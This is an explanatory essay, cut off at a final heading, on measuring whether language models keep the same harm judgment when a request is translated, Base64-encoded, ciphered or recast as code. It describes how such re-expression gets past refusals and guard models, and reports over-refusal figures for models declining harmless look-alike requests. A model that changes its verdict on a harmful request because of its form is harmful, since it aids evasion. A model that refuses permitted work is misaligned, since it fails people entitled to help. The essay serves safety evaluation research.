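# Keeping harm judgments stable when a request is translated into another form

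## How models learn to refuse, and why they can read other forms

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or defrauding someone. A refusal rests on a harm judgment, which is a decision by the model, or by a separate program that screens its traffic, about whether a request or an answer is acceptable. That judgment depends both on what the person wants and on the form of the request, meaning its language, encoding, notation or format. A model may decline a request in plain English but comply when the same request arrives in a cipher, in a less common language or inside a piece of program code.

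The usual explanation starts from the way developers build these models, in two phases that draw on very different amounts and kinds of text.

### Pretraining and safety training

In the first phase, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model learns Welsh, and what a comment in a computer program is for, without anyone explaining them, because they help it predict the text.

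Most companies don't release their training data, so the clearest view comes from a few fully open models. One is Apertus, built by two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, including program code and mathematical web pages. About 40% of the data is in languages other than English. Another open model is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Its pretraining text includes code from public repositories. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, also chose a collection of scientific papers that keeps the original LaTeX, the markup mathematicians use to type formulas, so that the model would learn the notation along with the content. Ciphers and encodings end up in pretraining data without anyone selecting them, because people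 post them on forums and explain them on web pages.

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse them until the second phase of training, called post-training. For Apertus, this phase began with about 4.2 million example conversations for the model to imitate. The developers then took about 450,000 further prompts, had several models answer each one, scored the answers, and trained Apertus to produce answers like those that scored well. Safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is a small part of post-training. Two collections in the Apertus conversations have safety or refusal in their names, and together they hold 57,601 examples, or 1.4% of the total. The true share is uncertain because other collections may contain some refusals and the scoring stage also rewarded safe answers. Post-training has since grown longer. *Apertus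 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists five stages, the last of which trains the smaller of its two models to follow a published charter of principles.

Safety examples are also mostly in English, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives practical reasons for this. Native speakers willing to write and check harmful requests are expensive to recruit. Machine translation should be cheaper, but safety-trained models often refuse to translate harmful requests. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds that most of the training methods were designed for English and need large labelled datasets, which most languages do not have.

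### One request in four forms

Here is a harmless request in four forms.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| English | How do I make pancakes? |
| Welsh | Sut ydw i'n gwneud crempogau? |
| Base64 | `SG93IGRvIEkgbWFrZSBwYW5jYWtlcz8=` |
| Code comment | `# Print the steps for making pancakes` |

Base64 is a standard way of writing computer data with 64 ordinary characters, and email programs use it for attachments. It turns every three bytes into four characters, so "How" becomes "SG93". There is no key and no secret, and anyone with the conversion table can reverse it. The code comment is a note that a programmer leaves for human readers, and its wording differs slightly from the other three. (Whether it is then strictly the same request is a matter of definition.)

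A large current chatbot can answer all four with a pancake recipe. This is unsurprising for English and code, but Welsh is much rarer in training data. *MrBERT* (2026) describes a family of models that analyse text rather than chat. Their pretraining data contains 6.1 trillion tokens, including 4.1 trillion of English, 157 billion of code and 0.95 billion of Welsh. Only about one token in 6,500 is Welsh, but that is still a lot of text. Irish, a related language, has even less in the same collection. *Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Irish grammar, and the best of them, GPT-5, scored 73.5% against 90.1% for fluent humans. However, recognising a question about pancakes takes much less than perfect grammar.

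Models' ability to read other forms has limits. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) reports that language models lack basic competence in the vast majority of the world's 3,800 or more written languages.

Models also decode familiar encodings more easily than unfamiliar ones. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, which gives 25 possible shifts, all equally simple. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reported that models of the time had real success only with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) concluded that models understand only the encodings that occur in their pretraining text, which is probably too strong. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it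 had to answer at once, but averaged 32% when prompted to work through the letters step by step. Many newer models write out such steps by default, so they have some chance of reading unfamiliar forms too.

### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining teaches a model to read and write in many forms, while safety training shows it refusals in only a few. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named the resulting failure mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken* (2023). It occurs when an input lies outside what safety training covered but inside what pretraining covered. The model can then understand the request and act on it, but nothing in its training has linked a request that looks like this one to a refusal.

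They distinguish this from a second cause of failure, competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text well, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals usually agree, but some prompts put them in conflict, and the model may then follow the instruction at the expense of safety. This can happen in ordinary English, on a subject that safety training covered thoroughly, so teaching the model to refuse in more languages would not remove it. A single prompt can involve both causes, which is a good reason for a test of re-expression (rewriting a request in another form while keeping its meaning) to change only the form.

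Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not fix competing objectives or mismatched generalization. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, which does not change with size. Mismatched generalization could get worse, because a more capable model can read more forms, and safety training may not cover them. They observed this with an encoding that a smaller model could not follow. A larger model could follow it, but its safeguards were weaker there than in plain text. They proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

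That study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Much stronger models have long since replaced them, so we can learn little about current systems from its measurements. Its explanation was also partly a guess, because Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. They acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

Open models make the mismatch in coverage easy to check. Apertus's pretraining data covered 1,811 languages and its post-training data covered 149, and only a small fraction of the post-training examples involved refusals. But this mismatch doesn't mean that refusals fail to carry over. A model might learn from English examples alone to decline a certain kind of help and then decline it in Welsh too, much as it can learn a fact in one language and report it in another. In experiments, how far this happens differs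 between [human languages and reversible encodings](#), and between models.

### How researchers test refusals

A test begins with a fixed set of harmful requests. Three sets come up again and again in this field:

- AdvBench is a collection of short English instructions to do something harmful.
- HarmBench has 200 standard harmful requests, plus others that involve copyright or depend on an accompanying text.
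- MultiJail holds the same harmful requests in English and nine other languages.

The researchers put each request to the model and label the answer. Wei and colleagues labelled answers by hand, but with thousands of answers most researchers now use a second language model, called a judge model. WildGuard is a common choice. The survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) describes it as a general model with seven billion parameters that was trained further to detect malicious intent in a request, assess whether an answer is unsafe, and tell whether an answer is a refusal. Judges make mistakes, so careful researchers check them. Neuwinger and colleagues gave 5,000 answers to two more judges from a different family of models, and the direction of their main results did not change.

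The harmful-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. It is subject to sampling error, even when a table reports it to one decimal place. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, used 100 requests from AdvBench for their main results. At that sample size, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

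A model that refused every request would get the best possible score on this measure, zero, but would be useless. Researchers therefore also report the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The most informative harmless requests are those that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process, which means stopping a program. To create such requests systematically, Neuwinger and colleagues removed the words that made a HarmBench request harmful, translated the remaining template into dozens of languages, and filled the gaps once with harmful words and once with harmless ones.

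Their results show why a test should measure false refusals as well as harmful answers. Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, each gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the translated harmful requests, but Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% of the harmless twins and GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8%. Both false refusal rates may be overstated, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels and found that some of the twins still read as harmful. But both models faced the same prompts, so labelling errors alone seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

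Li and colleagues put their harmful requests to GPT-4.1 mini in an encoding that was new to it, and its harmful-response rate was zero because it could not read the questions. It also scored zero on three ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic in the same encoding. A low harmful-response rate in some form therefore means little until researchers have shown that the model can do useful work in that form. The judge must also be able to read the answers, so Li and colleagues converted encoded answers back into plain text before scoring them.

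### Reading and changing a model's internal state

Tests of this kind cover only a model's inputs and outputs. To find out where a judgment goes wrong, researchers also look at activations, the numbers a model computes between request and answer. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. The smaller Apertus model has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token.

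A probe reads one property out of these lists. Researchers run the model on many requests labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations at one layer, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the numbers. If the classifier also works on requests it has not seen, information about harm is present at that layer. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) points out that this information can be present even in a model that goes on to give a harmful answer. A probe cannot establish that the model uses the information.

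Activation patching is the standard technique for testing whether a model's activations affect its answer. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save the activations at a chosen layer and position. They then run it on a second prompt, replace the activations at the same place with the saved ones, and check whether the answer changes. Suppose the first prompt asks for a pancake recipe and the second for a bread recipe. If the patched model starts describing pancakes, the activations at that place helped determine which dish it wrote about. The same procedure works with a request in English and its Welsh translation.

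Studies of activations give some reason to expect judgments to carry over between languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found evidence that multilingual models work out meaning in something close to English, whatever language they are reading or writing. It also found that the amount of vulgar vocabulary in the activations varied with the language, particularly when a model had no safety training in that language. The paper suggested that some languages may need their own safety training.

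## What counts as the same request and the same judgment

A harm judgment is stable if it stays the same whenever a request changes form but keeps its meaning. To test a model for this, researchers have to decide which requests mean the same thing and which judgments agree. They also have to compare judgments one request at a time, because a model can give harmful responses equally often in two forms and still judge many individual requests differently.

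### Two published definitions

Li and colleagues write the property as a pair of approximate equations. Call the model $f$ and the request $x$, and let $T$ be a rule that rewrites a request in another form. The model's answers to the original and the rewritten request are then $f(x)$ and $f(T(x))$. Converting both answers into a common form gives two texts that can be scored alike, $y$ for the original request and $y'$ for the rewritten one. One score, $U$, measures how well an answer does its task. Another, $A$, measures what they call alignment failure, which here means harmfulness. The target is

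$$U(y) \approx U(y') \quad \text{and} \quad A(y) \approx A(y').$$

Rewriting a request should leave the harm and usefulness scores roughly unchanged. The usefulness requirement rules out cases like GPT-4.1 mini's perfect score on harm in an encoding it could not read.

The equations describe a single request, but Li and colleagues measure averages over sets of requests, and an average can stay the same while individual judgments change. They also measure usefulness on exam-style questions and harmfulness on AdvBench. A model that answered the exam questions and declined the AdvBench requests would do well on both measures, even if in the new form it also refused every harmless question that mentioned a knife. Li and colleagues present the equations as an ideal from which to measure departures, and they set no threshold for an acceptable departure.

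In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) instead give a strong definition, which requires that a safe response to one input guarantee a safe response to every input with the same meaning. They make this precise with a one-to-one linking, $M$, between two sets of inputs, such as English requests and their Welsh translations. A system is "M-link safe" if a safe response to any input in one set guarantees a safe response to its partner in the other. To solve the problem for a whole class of linkings, such as all translations, a safeguard must make the system M-link safe for every linking in the class.

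This condition applies to each pair, so a change in one request cannot cancel out a change in another. But Broomfield and colleagues count two inputs as equivalent only if they convey the same core meaning and are equally harmful, so their harmfulness has to be judged first. If an automatic classifier does this and misjudges the Welsh version of a request, the pair is excluded as not equivalent, and the test misses the failure it was meant to find.

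Human labels avoid that problem, but requests with the same meaning are not always equally harmful. In its 2026 brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the same output may be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another. One way to handle this is to label the English request once and apply that label to each translation, which still assumes equal harm but makes the assumption explicit.

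The definition is also too easy to satisfy. A model that refuses everything is M-link safe. A model that gives a harmful answer to every harmful request is also M-link safe, because it never gives the safe response that would trigger the condition. Real models can approach this second case. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B had a harmful-response rate of about 80% in plain text and 78% in an encoding. Testing also can't guarantee that a model satisfies the definition. If 200 pairs produce no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence.

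### A two-sided definition

Research on a neighbouring problem offers something more workable. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied judge models that read a written safety policy and decide whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, has complied with it. They reworded the policy without changing its content and counted verdict flips, the cases in which the two wordings led to different verdicts. They also reran each judge on identical text, to see how often its verdict changed for no reason. The excess flip rate is the difference:

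$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T) = P_{\text{flip}}(T) - P_{\text{jitter}}.$$

A judge passes if this excess stays below a small tolerance for every rewording that keeps the content. The formula also works for requests, with $T$ rewriting the request instead of the policy. An excess of zero then means putting the request in another form changes the verdict no more often than asking again in the same form.

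Weng and colleagues pair this with a sensitivity test, in which they make the policy stricter or more lenient and check that verdicts move in the expected direction. A judge that ignored the policy would pass the first test but fail this one. For requests, the natural counterpart is a set of harmless requests that closely match the harmful ones. The model should answer the harmless requests in every form in which it refuses the harmful ones.

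Models can be too permissive or too strict. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated safety tests into 11 languages and ran two small open models on them. Outside English, Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) shows why sensitivity needs checking even when stability looks perfect. A guard model reads the user's request and the agent's steps so far, then decides whether to block the next step. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only the request and kept everything else identical to the byte. The most accurate guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did not change a single verdict in any of five languages. But when they deleted the request, its verdicts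 still matched those on the original wording in all 3,660 comparisons. It was judging from the agent's recorded steps, which happened to contain enough information. This is a good way to guard an agent, but the result doesn't show whether the model recognises the same request in German and Amharic.

A model's harm judgment is stable across two forms if the model can read both, its excess flip rate is small for harmful pairs and for harmless pairs, and it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones within each form.

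### Which rewrites keep the meaning

None of this helps unless the paired requests mean the same thing. Researchers can assume that more safely for some kinds of re-expression than for others, and the four common kinds fall into a fairly clear order.

Reversible encodings such as Base64 are the safest, because decoding restores the original text exactly. But Li and colleagues note that reversibility does not guarantee that the meaning survives. For example, a code that swaps the words "pancakes" and "omelettes" is reversible, but a reader who doesn't know about the code sees a clear request for the wrong dish. Encryption with a secret key is also reversible, but only for someone who has the key. Whether two forms count as the same request therefore depends on the reader, so a test needs to establish recoverability, meaning how well the particular model can work out what the rewritten request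 says. For this reason, Li and colleagues kept their rules simple, so that a model would not have to solve a puzzle as well as handle an unfamiliar form.

Translation usually preserves a request's meaning, but someone has to check. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) uses a sensible test: whether the translation preserves the requested action, its target, its constraints and its actionable content. Two judge models applied the test, and their pass rates for translated requests ranged from 86.5% to 100%. At the lowest rate, about one translation in seven does not match its original, and even a few percent of mismatched pairs is enough to obscure a small rate of flipped judgments.

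A safety-trained model asked to translate a harmful request may refuse or soften the text. If researchers drop the failures, the remaining requests are the milder ones. Al Sahili and colleagues found that 1.2% of the translations they audited were still in English, although they had passed the automatic format checks. A judge model rated 99.6% of assessed translations as faithful, but a check on meaning alone can miss untranslated text, because its meaning hasn't changed. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) combined automatic quality scores with ratings by native speakers and a back-translation check, which seems about the right amount of care.

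In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to 1.9 million responses to MultiJail requests. For each request in each language, they estimated the gap between how hard it was to handle safely and how hard it should have been, given its difficulty in English and the language's general difficulty. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps. But severe mistranslations were behind some of the largest gaps, and native speakers attributed others to cultural or conceptual mismatches that remained even in perfect translations. Reading the pairs where the judgment flipped would reveal both kinds of problem, which an average quality score would miss, and there are usually few enough pairs to read by hand.

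Recasting a request as code or mathematics is riskier because there is no standard procedure for it. Two competent translators will produce similar French sentences, but two programmers given the same request may choose different functions and inputs and include different amounts of detail. The result can easily lose the detail that made the request harmful, or gain one that the original lacked. The kind of answer may also change. A program that prints the steps would be a fair reply to the earlier code comment about pancakes, whereas the English question calls for a recipe. A reasonable check is to have someone who has not seen the original restate the recast request in plain English, then compare their version with the original.

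A change of answer format is the hardest change to treat as a rewording of the same request, because the model has to produce something different even though the subject stays the same. A dangerous request can become harmless if it calls for a yes-or-no answer, which cannot contain instructions. A form with compulsory fields can have the opposite effect, since it may call for details that the original request did not. A change of format can also make refusals harder to count. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a study of 12 Indic languages in which prompts that required JSON, a format for structured data, raised the number of recorded refusals without preventing harmful answers. For a fair comparison, both formats need room for the same content and for a refusal.

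### Changes that make a different request

Lists of prompt variations often group translation and encoding with changes that alter the request itself, such as adding a purpose. Someone who asks how to open a lock and says they are a locksmith has added information that the question alone lacks. The model may not believe it, but judging the two requests differently is not a sign of inconsistency. With role-play, the user asks for a scene in a story, and a good scene may contain no working instructions. Splitting a task into parts produces several smaller requests, many harmless on their own, so a model that answers one of these has not contradicted its refusal of the whole. Recognizing what the parts add up to is a real safety problem, but it is separate from keeping judgments stable across forms.

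Some published lists include more kinds of variants. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) groups role-play and past-tense variants with multilingual and encoded ones. A past-tense variant is arguably a different request, because it asks about history, even when the answer would be just as useful today. Broomfield and colleagues count a text as equivalent to the same text spread over several messages. That is defensible, since the words do not change, but the model has to reply to the early messages before it has seen the rest, so only its judgment after the last message is comparable with its judgment of the whole text.

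Weng and colleagues handle doubtful cases well by sorting policy rewrites into equivalent and nearly equivalent ones. Changing "must not" to "is prohibited from" is equivalent, while changing it to "should avoid" is only nearly so. Three people check each supposedly equivalent pair on six points, including scope and exceptions. The study counts a changed verdict on an equivalent pair as a failure, and uses changed verdicts on nearly equivalent pairs to measure how the judge responds to a small change in meaning. A test of requests could sort pairs the same way by comparing their action, target, constraints and content.

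### Counting verdict flips

Suppose a researcher puts 200 harmful requests to a model in English and then in Welsh. The model gives harmful answers to ten of the requests in English and to ten different ones in Welsh.

| | Harmful answer in Welsh | Safe answer in Welsh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer in English | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Safe answer in English | 10 | 180 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

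Of the 200 pairs, 20 (10%) are verdict flips, but the harmful-response rate is 5% in both languages, so comparing the rates alone would not reveal them. Of the 190 requests that got a safe answer in English, 10 got a harmful one in Welsh, a conditional rate of 5.3%.

A perfectly stable model with the same 5% rates would fail on the same ten requests both times, and its conditional rate would be zero. If the English result had no bearing on the Welsh one, the conditional rate would be about 5%. This model's rate is 5.3%, so knowing that it refused a request in English barely helps us predict what it will do in Welsh. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 190 requests, and anything from about 3% to 9% is plausible. A person who tried both languages would also get harmful answers to 20 requests instead of 10.

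Real systems behave like this. AgentDoG, one of the guards that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested, changed its verdict on 9.3% of 1,220 steps when they translated the user's request into Swahili. It still blocked every unsafe step, so all the changes were among the 868 safe ones. Yet the share of safe steps it blocked fell by only 0.9 percentage points. These figures imply that it allowed about 60 steps it had previously blocked and blocked a little over 50 it had previously allowed. Broomfield and colleagues report a similar pattern for harmful requests sent in one message and in several. The average harmful-response rates were close, at 21.0% and 24.1%, but many requests succeeded in only one of the two formats.

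The conditional rate is probably what a developer who has tested only in English would want to know. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes such an audit, which tested whether translation alone could elicit unsafe responses to prompts refused in English. The rate is worth calculating in both directions, though. Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 model configurations did worst in English, and an audit that starts from English refusals would miss the requests that those models handle safely only in other languages.

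### Flips that have nothing to do with form

A model whose output is partly random will sometimes give contradictory responses to the same prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts on four open models, five times at each of several temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, between 5% and 12% of prompts got more than one label across the five runs at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness, and between 13% and 24% did at temperature 1.

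These figures can't be subtracted directly from a flip rate. Five runs have more chances to disagree than two, and Larsen used three labels (refuse, partial and comply), so a move from refusal to a heavily hedged answer counted as a change. The right comparison is between pairs of runs with the same labels. If repeating the 200 English requests from the example produced 12 flips, Welsh would account for only the 8 additional flips, or 4% of requests instead of 10%.

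Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured the noise with a placebo, a version of the request with a trailing space added and double spaces removed. Unlike an exact rerun, this detects oversensitivity to trivial edits. The placebo changed few verdicts for most guards, but it changed 12.7% of them for gpt-oss-120b. If translation flipped 13% of verdicts, that would be strong evidence of a translation effect in a guard with a placebo rate near zero, but no evidence of one in gpt-oss-120b.

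Flips also matter more on clear requests than on ambiguous ones. In Larsen's closer study of one model, 89% of copyright-related prompts were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Some instability on copyright is understandable, since many people would hesitate over whether quoting a song is harmful. Weng and colleagues therefore separate clear cases from ambiguous ones and treat a flip on a clear case as a measurement failure.

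The judge model that labels the answers, called the grader, also adds noise. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the grader's instructions on the same task, and the harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Both forms therefore need the same grader with the same instructions, though even that may not be enough. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, a grader and native speakers gave the same score to 85% of English responses but only 78% of Hindi ones, so some apparent flips between English and Hindi would be the grader's mistakes.

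A model may give fewer harmful responses in another form because it cannot understand or write that form well. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) attributes one model's much lower harmful-response rate in Yoruba to poor comprehension rather than better safeguards. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) left HarmBench's copyright requests out of its comparison because the model under test could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all. This problem may be minor for stronger models. Zhang and colleagues suspected incomprehension in just one model family, and found it in only 2.2% of that family's safe responses.

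### Behavioural and structural safety

Safety reports normally give the rate of harmful responses to a standard set of prompts. Kaur says this measures behavioural safety, which is the refusal of particular formulations, rather than structural safety, which requires a model to avoid the harm however the request is worded. A good score on a standard test is evidence of structural safety only to the extent that it carries over to equivalent variants of the prompts and to new kinds of attack. Kaur therefore argues that developers should also report how consistent a model is across variants and how much its results differ between familiar and new attacks.

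The argument for this is partly statistical. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true harmful-response rate is probably below 0.57%, but only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the test to real use, the result sets no upper limit on harm in deployment, because the failures could all occur on kinds of prompts that the test hardly samples. Stability across forms is one such assumption. If it holds, an English test is also informative about Welsh and Base64, but until someone has checked, the score applies only to English.

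I would not read structural safety as something that a consistency score measures directly, but the recommendation does not depend on that.

Testing a request in ten forms samples more of a model's behaviour than testing it in one, but a model that passes in all ten could still fail in an eleventh. A model can also be consistent without being safe, for example if it answers every harmful request. Kaur's proposed reporting template has a row for consistency across types of rewrite. A natural way to fill it would be to report an excess flip rate for each type, separately for harmful and harmless pairs.

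Extra forms of a request should not inflate the apparent size of a test, because they tend to get the same verdict and so are not independent trials. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of variants per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between their verdicts. With 200 requests in ten forms each and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 prompts count as about 1,050 independent ones. If the model is perfectly stable, the correlation is 1 and they count as 200.

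## Whether the judgment ought to stay the same

A change in verdict between two forms of a request is a failure only if the two judgments should have agreed. We need an argument that they should have, because the way someone puts a request can reveal something about them, and an answer in one form can be more useful than the same answer in another.

### The argument from consequences

The main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

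1. Whether a model should help depends on what its answer would enable people to do, and on who those people are.
2. For anyone who can read the new form, putting a request in another form changes neither of these.
3. So the model should make the same harm judgment in both forms.

The first premise refers to people because a model rarely has information about who is asking. If it answers a question about opening locks, it is in effect answering everyone who would send that question: people locked out of their homes, apprentice locksmiths and a few burglars. Translating the question into Welsh makes the group smaller, but each member gets the same instructions. A determined burglar who knows no Welsh can still get them by running both the question and the answer through a translation program.

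Developers' published rules fit this premise fairly well. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. One of them is minimizing harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A boundary against helping to make biological weapons would be of little use if it applied only in English. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A request in an unfamiliar encoding is a small example of such a situation.

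The conclusion doesn't depend on having rules of this kind, because an emphasis on character supports stability too. The blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. If a bilingual pharmacist refused to supply a poison when asked in English but supplied it when asked in French, we wouldn't attribute the refusal to good character.

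### Fairness between speakers

A second argument applies to human languages and would hold even if nobody exploited the gaps on purpose. A developer that offers a model to the public owes speakers of every language the same protection and help.

Protection matters most when the person asking is the one at risk. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model not to give advice on methods of suicide, but to convey that the person is not alone and that help exists. If a model does this in English but lists methods in Yoruba, it fails a Yoruba speaker in crisis, even if no English speaker ever discovers the difference.

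The same reason applies to requests that should be answered. A parent who asks in Welsh which household cleaners are dangerous to mix needs the answer as much as one who asks in English. For its own consumer products, OpenAI promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It also promises that localization (adapting a product to a place or language) will not override any principle above the weakest level of the Spec, except to comply with the law. The company counts both promises among its "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the October 2026 version.

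Speakers are owed a good judgment, and equality follows if everyone gets one. Consistently bad judgments would not meet this duty. Extra refusals cannot make up for extra harmful answers, since both let the same speakers down.

The fairness argument applies to languages but not to encodings such as Base64. Base64 is nobody's first language, and a person who uses it could almost always have written plain text instead. The case for judging an encoded request the same way as its plain-text version therefore has to rest on consequences.

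### Form as evidence of intent

Someone who accepts that consequences decide the matter could still object that a request's form is evidence about who is asking. Most people write plainly, and a person who encodes a question about locks may be trying to get it past a filter. Burglars may therefore make up a larger share of the people who encode the question than of those who ask it plainly.

This is right in principle, but the strength of the evidence varies enormously. It depends on how common the form is among people with a harmful purpose compared with everyone else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

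$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{form})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{form})} = \frac{P(\text{form} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{form} \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

The left side gives the odds that a sender has a harmful purpose, given the form they used. The right side multiplies the odds before considering the form by a ratio that measures how much the form reveals about their purpose.

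Suppose a million people ask the question about locks, and 1,000 of them are burglars. The percentages below, which are invented, show what share of each group chooses each form.

| Form | Burglars who use it | Others who use it | Burglars' share of its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 1 (0.1%) | 999 (0.1%) | 0.1% |
| Base64 | 20 (2%) | 4,995 (0.5%) | 0.4% |
| A cipher invented for the conversation | 50 (5%) | 100 (0.01%) | 33% |

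In this example, using Welsh is no evidence that someone is a burglar, because burglars and other people are equally likely to use it. Burglars are four times as likely as other people to use Base64, but about 249 of every 250 people who use it are harmless. Using the invented cipher is strong evidence, because hardly anyone except a burglar would bother with it.

The real proportions would depend on the product. Programmers use Base64 to check that their software handles it properly, and puzzle fans enjoy ciphers. In a coding tool, a request inside a code comment is ordinary. OpenAI notes that some developers pass a model's output straight to an application, which typically requires a precise format. Asking for a rigid format in that setting is therefore almost no evidence of intent.

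How much suspicion should change the verdict depends on the stakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the sender has a harmful purpose, $B$ the benefit of answering a harmless sender and $C$ the cost of answering a harmful one. Answering does more good than harm when

$$p < \frac{B}{B + C}.$$

If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the threshold is about 1%. The model should then answer the question about locks in English, Welsh and Base64, and refuse it in the invented cipher. A pancake recipe can do no harm, so no cipher should matter. A weapon that could kill thousands is so harmful that the model should refuse in plain English too. The form can therefore change the decision only for requests in between, where a modest shift in suspicion crosses the threshold.

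Evidence of evasion can also justify only answering a question in English and refusing it in cipher. It doesn't justify the failure that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt set out to explain, in which a model refuses in English and complies in cipher. If anything, the objection makes that failure look worse, since the model is more helpful to the group that includes more people who intend harm.

A request's form might instead suggest innocence, for example if few burglars knew Welsh. But if a model were more lenient in Welsh for that reason, burglars would soon start using translation programs, and Welsh would no longer be evidence of innocence. When a model judges every form alike, people with something to hide have less reason to encode their requests, so those who still send Base64 are more likely to be programmers. Odd forms are therefore suspicious today partly because models judge them inconsistently.

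With human languages, there is also a moral reason to set this kind of evidence aside. Even if fraudulent requests were more common in one language, treating that language as a warning sign would put every speaker under suspicion for something they didn't choose and can't easily change. Someone using a homemade cipher, by contrast, can easily drop it if asked.

### Better evidence than form

Models usually have better evidence about intent, starting with what the person has said. OpenAI says a model should refuse if a user wants help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume in order to buy enough explosives. If the user simply asks for the bomb's volume, OpenAI says the model should give it, as $\frac{4}{3}\pi$ cubic metres, with a brief safety note.

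The formula is in any school textbook, so what the answer enables can hardly explain the difference. OpenAI's reason is that helping someone who has announced an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse it. This is an exception to the premise that only consequences matter, but the judgment should still stay the same across translations, because the announced purpose is part of what the request means. The bomb builder should therefore get a refusal in Welsh too.

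Earlier messages matter too. The October 2026 Spec has a new subsection that, according to Newsroom America, explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions. Someone who is refused in English and then sends the same request in Base64 has revealed much more about their intentions than someone who starts with Base64. A model can reasonably respond to that sequence without treating Base64 as suspicious in general.

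Under the 2025 rules, a model without such context should typically assume good intentions and help if the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so it couldn't ask "Why did you write this in Base64?" for that purpose.

Companies can also respond to evasion without changing any individual answer. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in force since 20 November 2026, warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access to its systems. This treats evasion as misconduct in its own right. Evasion is easier to detect across an account than in a single message, because a hundred encoded requests on dangerous subjects are much stronger evidence than one.

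### When a new form changes what the answer enables

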